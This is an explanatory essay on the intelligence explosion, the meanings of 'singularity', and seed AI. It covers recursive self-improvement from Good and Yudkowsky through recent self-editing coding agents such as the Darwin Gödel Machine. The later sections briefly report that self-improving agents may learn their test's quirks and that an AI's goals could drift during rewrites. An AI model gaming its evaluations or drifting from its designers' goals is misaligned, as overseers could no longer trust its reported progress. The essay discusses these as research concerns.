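# The intelligence explosion, seed AI and the computational singularity

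## What futurists mean by the singularity and the intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems. The technological singularity is a looser term for a turning point in the history of technology. Futurists use it to mean runaway machine intelligence, a limit on what anyone can predict, or very fast change. Mathematicians and statisticians first voiced both ideas in the 1950s and 1960s, and science-fiction writers and futurists took them up in the following decades. By 2026, economists, philosophers and staff of the leading AI companies were also writing about them.

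Most versions of the idea centre on a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which people build an AI system, the system helps to build a more capable one, and the more capable one helps more. One version starts from a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve its own design. In another, computers do the research that makes computers faster. The usual end point is superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. People who take the loop seriously still disagree about how strong it would be and what might stop it, partly because they use the same words for different things.

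### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion". Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself has three steps:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses every human being, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
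2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind."

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations sometimes leave out this condition.

The third step has a small gap, although it seems to follow almost automatically from the definition, since a machine that beats people at everything beats them at engineering. Good compares the machine with any single person, but large teams build advanced computers over many years, and a machine could outthink every member of a team without outperforming the team. Running many copies of the machine might close the gap, but the argument would then depend on how much hardware is available, which is not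 part of any of the three steps.

The larger omission is that Good's steps don't specify how much each machine improves on the last or how long each takes to build. An explosion needs the process to repeat, with the first machine designing a second and the second a third. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay published by the research organisation Forethought, describes this repetition as implicit in Good's passage. But repetition alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none ever reaches 120. Or suppose the gains never shrink but each new machine takes thirty years to build. Ability then rises without limit, but too slowly to be called an explosion.

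Good's short 1962 chapter *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* sketches a route to the intelligence explosion. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby for many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was put together, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good called the development that would follow "explosive", and described it in a footnote as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He gave no figure for the speed, but he expected fields such as medicine to make giant strides every month.

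Good wrote in the chapter that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case computers would be "merely fantastically useful" for jobs such as retrieving information and translating languages. He thought there was probably no ceiling. He added that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. An editor of the volume objected in brackets that some scientific problems may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. Good's guess for the date was 1978. In the later paper he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Neither forecast came true, which counts against his timing but doesn't refute the three steps of his argument.

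### How "singularity" came to mean several things

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In mathematics, it means a point where a function stops behaving regularly, sometimes because its value goes to infinity, as 1/*x* does when *x* shrinks to zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole.

In a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology. In Ulam's paraphrase, this progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The remark contains nothing about thinking machines, and it is a one-sentence, secondhand account of a private conversation, so it has little value as a forecast. Later writers took from it the word "singularity" and the idea that acceleration might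 end in a break.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word in its modern sense. According to the encyclopaedia article *Technological singularity*, he began in 1983 with an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he presented the text that most people cite, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In it he quoted von Neumann's remark, but he thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and wrote that without it the world would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

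Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, a very close link between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued by analogy that progress would then accelerate. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can run what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals, and Vinge saw no reason why they would not create even more intelligent minds in even less time.

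Vinge concluded from this in 1993 that the singularity is a point where "our old models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers had felt it first, as an opaque wall across the future, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His lecture slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), explain why he chose the word. He meant that some regularity is lost, as in mathematics, though not necessarily because anything becomes infinite. He also meant that the rules change profoundly, as in physics, and that what lies beyond is intrinsically less knowable than what came before.

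Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the idea to a wide public and changed its emphasis again. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines the singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" and its impact so deep that human life changes irreversibly. This makes it a period rather than a point, although a few lines earlier Kurzweil also wrote of a transforming "event" looming in the first half of the twenty-first century. His account includes self-improving machines. In a question-and-answer text on the book, he described nonbiological intelligence that has access to its own design and improves itself in ever quicker cycles. But he based the account on a broader claim that each generation of technology speeds up the creation of the next, and he gave that claim its own growth equation.

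The trend that writers in this tradition cite most often is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles roughly every two years. Futurists tend to use a looser form. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, took it to mean that computing power doubles every year and a half. This is exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays fixed. At Hutter's rate, computing power grows about a thousandfold in fifteen years and about a millionfold in thirty.

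An exponential curve has no special point. From anywhere on it, past growth looks gentle and future growth looks steep, and this is still true ten doublings later. Moore's law alone therefore doesn't imply a turning point at any particular date. A turning point could come from super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising without limit. It could also come from crossing a threshold that has consequences of its own. Vinge insisted on a threshold of this kind, the creation of the first mind smarter than any human.

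Faster chips also need not produce smarter programs. In 2005, Vinge suggested that the maximum effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so that each doubling of that power would add the same fixed amount.

### Which claims conflict

By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many meanings that Yudkowsky (2007), who worked on self-improving AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the discussion into three schools. He identified a core claim and a more ambitious strong claim for each.

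The accelerating change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that people underestimate future change. They expect about as much change as they have already lived through, but technological change feeds on itself and so accelerates. The school's strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

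In Vinge's event horizon school, the premise is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past and be weirder than most science fiction. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, a person must play as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable.

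Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would yield about ten in total, counting itself, before the chain died out. If the average is above one, the chain can keep growing until it reaches physical limits.

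Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. Acceleration makes it likelier that technology will reach the point of improving on human minds, and improved minds would both improve intelligence further and make the future strange. But someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the other two schools. The event horizon school holds that no such forecast is possible, and the intelligence explosion school implies that the forecast is far too slow, because researchers who think at the speed of transistors will not be limited to the pace of human researchers. The strong claims of these two schools also conflict, since someone who holds that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable cannot consistently predict that it will contain a rapid climb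 to superintelligence.

The strong event horizon claim looks like the weakest of the three. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win, and predicting the outcome is often what matters. In 2005 Vinge wrote that what comes beyond the singularity is "less" knowable than what came before, a much more modest claim than the one Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge's school.

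Two years later, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) made finer distinctions and found nine meanings in the literature. He blamed the confusion partly on writers, including Vinge, who combine several meanings. Five of the nine could come true even if no machine were smarter than a person.

| Meaning in Sandberg's list | What it claims | Does it need minds smarter than people? |
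|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than humans | Yes |
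| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge cannot show what comes next | In Vinge's version |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | In some versions |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rewards and instability, then a crisis | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it stops speeding up | No |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date | No |

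Superintelligence could also arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg turned an informal sketch of Yudkowsky's into a small model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*. People are poor at telling apart machines that are far below human level, so for a long time they notice no progress. When machine intelligence crosses the narrow range within which humans differ from each other, progress seems to leap, even though the machines have improved by the same amount every year.

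Some entries in the list exclude each other. The inflexion point assumes that growth has a ceiling. Sandberg's example is knowledge, *X*, in a universe with only a finite amount, *K*, worth finding out. *X* grows at the rate *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*, so growth is nearly exponential at first and slows to zero as *X* approaches *K*. This is incompatible with infinite progress in the same quantity. Yudkowsky refused to count the inflexion point as a school because it is only a definition. Calling the singularity the moment of fastest change gives no reason to think that moment important. That seems a fair complaint about the definition, but the underlying growth curve is a serious hypothesis. On a long enough timescale, the steep part of the curve would be a very brief transition from primitive technology to finished technology.

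Sandberg noted further ambiguities that apply to the whole list. The change might begin with a single machine or small group, or it might spread across the entire economy. It might run on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Writers also differ over whether the important thing is a point in time, a process or a long trend. The word "singularity" has also led people to assume that any technological singularity must involve a literal mathematical infinity, and so to dismiss the subject as unphysical.

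### Explosion and singularity, speed and intelligence

Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, addressed that confusion by defining the terms. He reserves "singularity" for an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time and uses "explosion" for a rapid increase. An intelligence explosion would take intelligence rapidly and far beyond the human level, while an intelligence singularity would make it infinite by some definite date. In Hutter's terms, Good and Vinge both described an explosion, since nothing in Vinge's account has to become infinite.

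Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict sense. He adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that converting the whole planet into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says it is unclear whether anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. A model that contains an infinity can still accurately describe a long period of growth before it stops fitting.

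Whether a measure of intelligence becomes infinite can also depend on the scale. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence at time *t* is simply *t*, on a scale where perfect play scores 1. Its score rises steadily to 1 and stops. If the same program is scored by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, the new score passes 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 and goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1, although the program plays no differently. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one. A steep rise on a graph of "intelligence" therefore shows little unless the scale is specified.

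Hutter also distinguishes intelligence from speed. A speed explosion is a rapid increase in computational resources, and it need not make anything more intelligent. If two programs give the same answer to every question but one is faster, it is hard to rank them by intelligence. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, extra speed could not improve on the perfect strategy, which is easy to find. Vinge had made a related point about a dog's mind running very fast. Hutter acknowledges that the distinction is blurred, because many AI algorithms give better answers when they have more computation, and in those cases speed produces something that looks like intelligence.

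"Computational singularity" is not a settled technical term, and it appears neither among Sandberg's nine meanings nor in Hutter's glossary. It best fits the speed version of the idea, in which computing power, and with it the speed of machine thought, grows without apparent limit within a short span of human time. Hutter calls this a "speed explosion", or a "speed singularity" if the growth is literally infinite, and traces the scenario to an argument Yudkowsky made in 1996. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and computers do the research, then each doubling shortens the calendar time to the next. This is a claim about hardware and time, and it implies superintelligence only if faster thought, or more of it, amounts to better thought.

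### What the terms mean in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky eventually advised readers to forget the word "Singularity". He complained that the word once had a much narrower meaning and had since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and that the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. Recent researchers have largely followed this advice and gone back to Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion", though with a changed meaning.

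*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the definition probably reflects how people close to the technology now use the term. Three years of advances in three months, or twelve times the previous pace, would meet the definition.

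This definition requires less of the first machine than Good's does. Good began with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his loop used only one of those activities, designing machines. Chan and colleagues keep only that one, which they call AI research and development. A system that was superb at AI research but poor at law or poetry could start an explosion by their definition, though it would not count as ultraintelligent by Good's. Their definition also concerns a rate of progress, which an observer could at least try to measure, whereas Good's concerned how far machines would surpass human minds.

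Chan and colleagues divide the advances that could drive an intelligence explosion into two kinds. Hardware advances provide more and better chips. Software advances improve the algorithms, data, code and working methods that go into AI, so developers can get more out of the chips they already have. If a new method halves the computation a system needs for a job, the same data centre can run twice as many copies of it without new hardware. Software also has a faster feedback loop, because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. For that reason, they concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which software advances alone cause the acceleration.

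Hutter considered nearly this case in 2012 and came to a different conclusion. He wrote that an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" in a virtual society with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the algorithms improve. He gave little argument for this judgement. He also used "explosion" to mean intelligence far beyond the human level, whereas Chan and colleagues mean a burst of fast progress, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. The remaining question is how much better software can get on the same machines.

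*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought publication, distinguishes intelligence explosions by how much of the supply chain AI has to improve. In a software intelligence explosion, AI has to improve only software. An AI-technology explosion also requires it to improve chip technology, and a full-stack explosion requires it to improve chip production as well. Delays are shortest in the software loop, which requires training new models, and longest in chip production, which requires building new factories. If the software loop is too weak to sustain an explosion by itself, one of the wider loops might still do so.

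*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) distinguishes the intelligence explosion from two effects it might have on the rest of the world, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion. The technology explosion is the rapid invention that might follow once AI can replace human researchers in every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. The industrial explosion would be a rapid growth in physical production. The distinction is useful because one explosion might not lead to the next. AI might improve itself quickly but still have to wait for slow laboratory experiments in biology, and new inventions can't be mass-produced until there are factories to make them. Kurzweil's singularity would require all three explosions because it involves the transformation of all human life.

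Even within AI, "intelligence explosion" can refer to growth in more than one quantity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that recent mathematical models often track the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research labour a given stock of chips can supply. In such a model, the number or speed of workers grows while their ability stays fixed, so the essay suggests "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" as a more accurate name. It treats these models as something of a lower bound, since AIs doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

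The same essay uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, to include an AI that edits its own files, an AI that builds an entirely new system, cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, it has already begun in a small way, with AI systems that help write the code for new ones. Yudkowsky originally had something much narrower in mind, a single AI that is smart enough to rewrite itself and gets better at doing so each time.

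## Seed AI: a program that improves its own design

Yudkowsky called such a program a "seed AI" and said in *Re: AI* (1999), a message to a mailing list, that he had invented the term. He expected a seed AI to keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build new infrastructure with nanotechnology. He developed the idea in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002).

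### What the first system must be able to do

A seed AI has to read its own code, understand why each part is there, change it and test the change. Yudkowsky summed up the abilities this takes as "represent, notice, understand, invent", and held that an AI must acquire them in that order. According to his glossary in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an AI can represent a thing if it has data structures that can hold it. It can notice the thing if it can tell a version that makes sense from a string of random numbers, and it understands it if it can see what the thing is for and how it fits into a larger whole. To invent, it has to start from a high-level goal and design something that meets it, such as a bicycle for rapid transportation.

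A compiler translates human-written code into machine instructions and often speeds it up, but unlike a seed AI, it doesn't understand what the code is for. For example, programmers can build a stack, a store that returns the last item put in, as a row of adjacent memory cells or as a chain of linked ones. A compiler treats these as two unrelated pieces of code. An AI that understood the purpose of a stack would know that they do the same job and could swap one for the other. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought even this was beyond the AI of the day, but today's coding agents do it routinely.

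*Seed AI*, an encyclopaedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that the program must keep its original goals through every rewrite. If its goals drifted as it grew more capable, it would get better at something its designers never asked for.

A seed AI could start out less intelligent than a human. *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky began in 1999, described the seed as "initially dumber than human". His main reason for thinking this could work was that people are poor programmers. They evolved to see and socialise, and they write software the way a blind painter would paint, one dot at a time. An AI could have a sense for code comparable to human vision, and it would work quickly without getting bored. Compilers already beat people at routine low-level optimisation for these reasons, with almost no intelligence. An AI well below human level overall might therefore still program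 better than the people who built it. This has partly proved correct. AI systems became strong programmers while they were still weak at many things people find easy, although they learned from human-written code and not from a purpose-built sense.

Yudkowsky thought that programmers would have to build a working general intelligence, however feeble, before recursive self-improvement could begin. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". At first, the program could improve only small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that the programmers supplied, and the programmers would do nearly all of the useful work.

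### One turn of the loop

A single cycle of self-improvement goes roughly like this:

1. The program examines its own code and looks for something to improve.
2. It works out what the weak part is for and designs a replacement.
3. It puts the replacement into a copy of itself.
4. It tests the copy against the original.
5. If the copy does better, the copy takes over and the cycle begins again.

The cycle can fail at the start because the program finds nothing to improve. Yudkowsky distinguished four stages of self-improvement, which differ in how soon the program runs out of improvements to make.

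| Stage | How the AI improves itself | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It applies a fixed set of routines to all its code | When it has used each routine everywhere it fits |
| 2 | It searches through possible changes | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and the kinds of gain are limited |
| 3 | It can always see many possible improvements, mostly minor | Only its programmers can make it smart enough to see new kinds |
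| 4 | Some of its own improvements make it smart enough to see new kinds | When a round of improvements reveals too few new ones |

Open-ended self-improvement, in which progress continues without programmers, comes after the fourth stage. Reaching it depends on whether climbing one rung of improvement reveals enough new improvements to reach the next, which Yudkowsky called the ladder question. He admitted that nobody knew at which rung this would begin to be true.

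A change can also break the system. If the new copy crashes, the program can discard it and lose little, but subtler faults are more dangerous. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, pointed out that bugs with no visible effect on performance will pass the tests and accumulate over generations, much as mutations do in living things. Eventually the system may malfunction or start to misjudge its successors.

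A self-improving program can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be better. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving a spare word to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would break every existing gene that contains the word unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Evolution cannot make such a change because it has no foresight, whereas human programmers routinely plan coordinated changes. A seed AI would need the same ability, or it would have to go through versions that are temporarily worse.

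The test may measure the wrong thing. Yampolskiy argues that no change is purely an improvement, since a gain in one area usually brings a loss in another. If one version of a program plays better chess and another plays better poker, it is unclear which is more intelligent. He adds that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. This difficulty seems less serious than he suggests, because many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, a program can recognise a correct factorisation that it could never have found. But a loop that keeps whichever version scores best will produce systems that are good at the test and may not be good at anything else.

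Yampolskiy also sketched a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was one of the original program's steps toward the solution, so the original could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "can". A program that would need a thousand years to solve a problem directly might spend one day rewriting itself and another day finding the answer. In a sense the original could always have solved the problem, but the rewrite still saved almost a thousand years.

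He also lists a limit on information, which he takes from Mahoney. If a program rewrites itself without outside input, anyone who has the first version can reproduce the *n*th by running the process *n* times. The *n*th version therefore contains only about log *n* more bits of information than the first, or about 20 extra bits after a million rewrites. But a program can gain a lot of ability while adding little information in this sense. A chess program that learns by playing against itself adds almost no information to the rules of chess, yet it can become far stronger than any human player. The limit also stops applying once the program learns from the outside world.

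J. S. Hall makes a more modest point that is harder to answer. If people can eventually build an AI equal to a human, that AI could also build its equal, but it does not follow that either the people or the AI could improve themselves without limit.

### Weak and strong recursion

Even a loop that avoids all these failures may produce little improvement if each gain barely helps with the next. In 2002 Yudkowsky distinguished between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays the same while the thing it works on grows. Human culture has grown exponentially because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains that do the learning have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought this process might be slower than exponential at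 first, when the AI is not yet very capable, and faster later.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses money to explain the difference between a one-time improvement and one that compounds. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. Another person puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests four-fifths of the interest. Their holdings grow by 4% a year and double in about eighteen years. A compiler that optimises its own code resembles the single bond. It makes itself faster, but the faster version has no new ways to make programs faster. Yampolskiy suggests, using illustrative figures, that it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing.

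Yudkowsky's test for strong recursion is to add to what a process has accumulated and see how much its rate of progress changes. He applied it to chip design after a commenter argued that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He imagined Intel's engineers having only 1998 computers, or receiving 2018 computers in sealed boxes, which would give them more computing power but no knowledge of future technology. He guessed that either change would shift the eighteen-month doubling time by only a month or so, because computing power wasn't what limited the engineers' progress.

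If the engineers were simulated human minds running on the chips they design, chips six doublings ahead of their own would let them think and work 64 times as fast in calendar time, and progress would speed up by the same factor. "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers," Yudkowsky wrote. He did not consider the scenario realistic, and he thought it left out the most interesting part of an intelligence explosion because the engineers become faster but no smarter.

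One commenter objected that modern chips are too complex to design without powerful computers, and that the machines of 1998 could not have simulated them. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could have linked many old machines together at a tolerable cost, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. He had no figures from Intel, so his estimate of a month is a guess. But the contrast doesn't depend on that estimate, because even if old computers had doubled the time between generations of chips, the effect would have been small compared with a factor of 64.

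In the same discussion, the economist Robin Hanson objected that such a loop would not necessarily accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed and said that even a recursive process could be stuck "for a billion years" if its output was flat.

### Eurisko, the Gödel machine and Yampolskiy's classes

Researchers had tried to build self-improving programs long before the term "seed AI" existed. The best-known is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It applied heuristics, rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, and could also modify them. According to Yudkowsky, it did at least one thing no human had done in fields ranging from game-playing to complex circuit design. In *The Plan to Singularity* he called it the best existing example of a seed AI, although in 2002 he acknowledged that the results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated.

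The heuristics Eurisko devised for itself were not good enough to keep producing better ones, which is the step that matters most for a seed AI. A program can thus have complete access to its own rules and still lack the understanding to improve them much. By 2008 Yudkowsky was comparing Eurisko to an investor whose bonds pay too little interest to buy many more.

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that guards against bad changes by requiring mathematical proof. The machine may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it can expect to achieve the goal its designers gave it.

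But useful proofs of this kind are almost impossible to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that writes software. Even an apparently useful tool, such as one that runs tests, may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup. Whether it does depends on how the underlying model was trained, which no theorem captures. Yampolskiy adds that, by Löb's theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own soundness unless it is inconsistent. A machine that relies on such a system therefore has trouble proving that a successor with the same reasoning will be trustworthy.

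In 2015, Yampolskiy sorted self-changing software into three types by how deep the changes go. Self-modification alters code without improving it, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Self-improvement tunes a program for its task but keeps the basic algorithm, so the easy gains soon run out. Recursive self-improvement can repeatedly replace the algorithm with a completely different one, and each version is better than the last at making further improvements. At the time, he knew of no working software of the third type.

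Extra hardware alone doesn't count as recursive improvement. A program that gets more memory may run better, but it doesn't become better at improving itself. Yampolskiy says the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory to qualify. He also distinguishes direct self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes itself, from indirect self-improvement, in which people and AI systems make them together.

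### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built programs that edit their own code and keep the changes that work. Each is a coding agent, made up of a language model and a surrounding program called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model instructions and tools and organises its work. Writing a better scaffold is a programming task, so an agent that is good at programming can try to improve its own.

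The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with experiments. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance of being picked. The chosen agent studies the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

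Keeping the weaker versions helps the system escape local optima, because a change that looks useless now may become valuable when combined with a later one. Over 80 rounds, the system developed better editing tools, ways to handle long texts and a procedure for reviewing its own work. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran what amounts to Yudkowsky's test for recursion, using a version in which the unchanged original agent wrote all the modifications. The full system did better, so the improved agents must have been better at making further improvements. This is evidence of feedback, but not of feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate. A version without an archive, which always built on the latest agent, also did worse than the full system.

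However, the system could not change the language model inside the agent or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks will be better at rewriting itself. That is plausible, but in their experiments on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the agents used one model to rewrite their code and another to solve the tasks. The scores are therefore only an indirect measure of skill at self-modification.

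Newer systems mostly improve the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its descendants do as well as by its own score. An agent with a mediocre score can still produce strong descendants. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem instead of between tests.

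*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) changes the evidence that an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent a single failed attempt, which might reflect a general weakness or just an awkward task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can show an agent its attempts at several tasks, so repeated mistakes stand out, or another agent's attempt at the same task, so it can learn from the comparison. The agent changes its scaffold but not its model.

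The table includes one more agent, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, whose results appear in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

| System | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Random subset of SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
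| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because they used different models and often different selections of tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine's starting score on Polyglot was higher than any score the Darwin Gödel Machine reached, so its better result owes much to a stronger starting point. The gains within each row are still large, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's came entirely from rewriting the scaffold around a fixed model.

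It is harder to say where the gains stop. The Darwin Gödel Machine had half of the SWE-bench tasks still unsolved when its run ended, but the researchers had set the run at 80 rounds, so this doesn't reveal a ceiling. The Mendel Gödel Machine scored 93.3% on Polyglot, which left little room for improvement on that test, and 78.3% on a selection of 60 SWE-bench tasks. Its Polyglot score rose to 96.9% when Liu and colleagues moved the finished scaffold to another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a change the system could not have made itself.

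A frozen model probably sets a ceiling on self-improvement. Better tools and instructions can bring out more of what the model is able to do, but the errors that then remain are the model's own. Liu and colleagues' mathematical model of the search has a similar ceiling built in. It treats a scaffold as *L* parts, of which *d* are faulty, and assumes that a task needs *k* of the parts to work. The chance of success is then ((*L* − *d*)/*L*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 100 parts and tasks that need four of them, an agent with 20 faulty parts solves about 41% of tasks, one with 10 solves about 66%, and one with none solves them all and has nothing left to fix. The agents also do not get better at repairs as they improve, because the chance of fixing a faulty part, once an agent has picked it out, is always the same. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is weak self-improvement. The mathematical model is a simplification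 for comparing search methods, so it does not settle how real agents behave.

Real agents also seem to get stuck in local optima. The newsletter Turing Post reports that giving agents two to eight times as much computation helped on easier tasks but made almost no difference on the hardest. The agents kept correcting details and rarely recognised that their whole approach was wrong.

An agent may also learn the quirks of its test instead of becoming a better programmer. Zhang and colleagues found that the features their system discovered still helped with other models and tasks, so at least some of the improvement was general. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a newer system, AIDE², guards against this problem by keeping a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

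### From a lone program to a whole company

In 2001 Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single seed AI that would improve itself to superintelligence very quickly. A modern AI system is poorly suited to this. Most of its ability lies in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in readable code, and neither people nor AI systems can yet tell what each weight is for. To create a more capable successor, an AI has to work on the process that produces the weights, which includes the training data, the training code and the tests. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but left this for future work because it takes so much computation.

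AI companies routinely train new models, so their self-improvement loop involves the whole organisation. Hanson had described something similar in *Fund UberTool?*, an essay about an imaginary company whose tools help to improve one another. The company keeps its main improvements to itself and concentrates on tools that make its own tool developers more productive. This process doesn't require any single program to understand itself.

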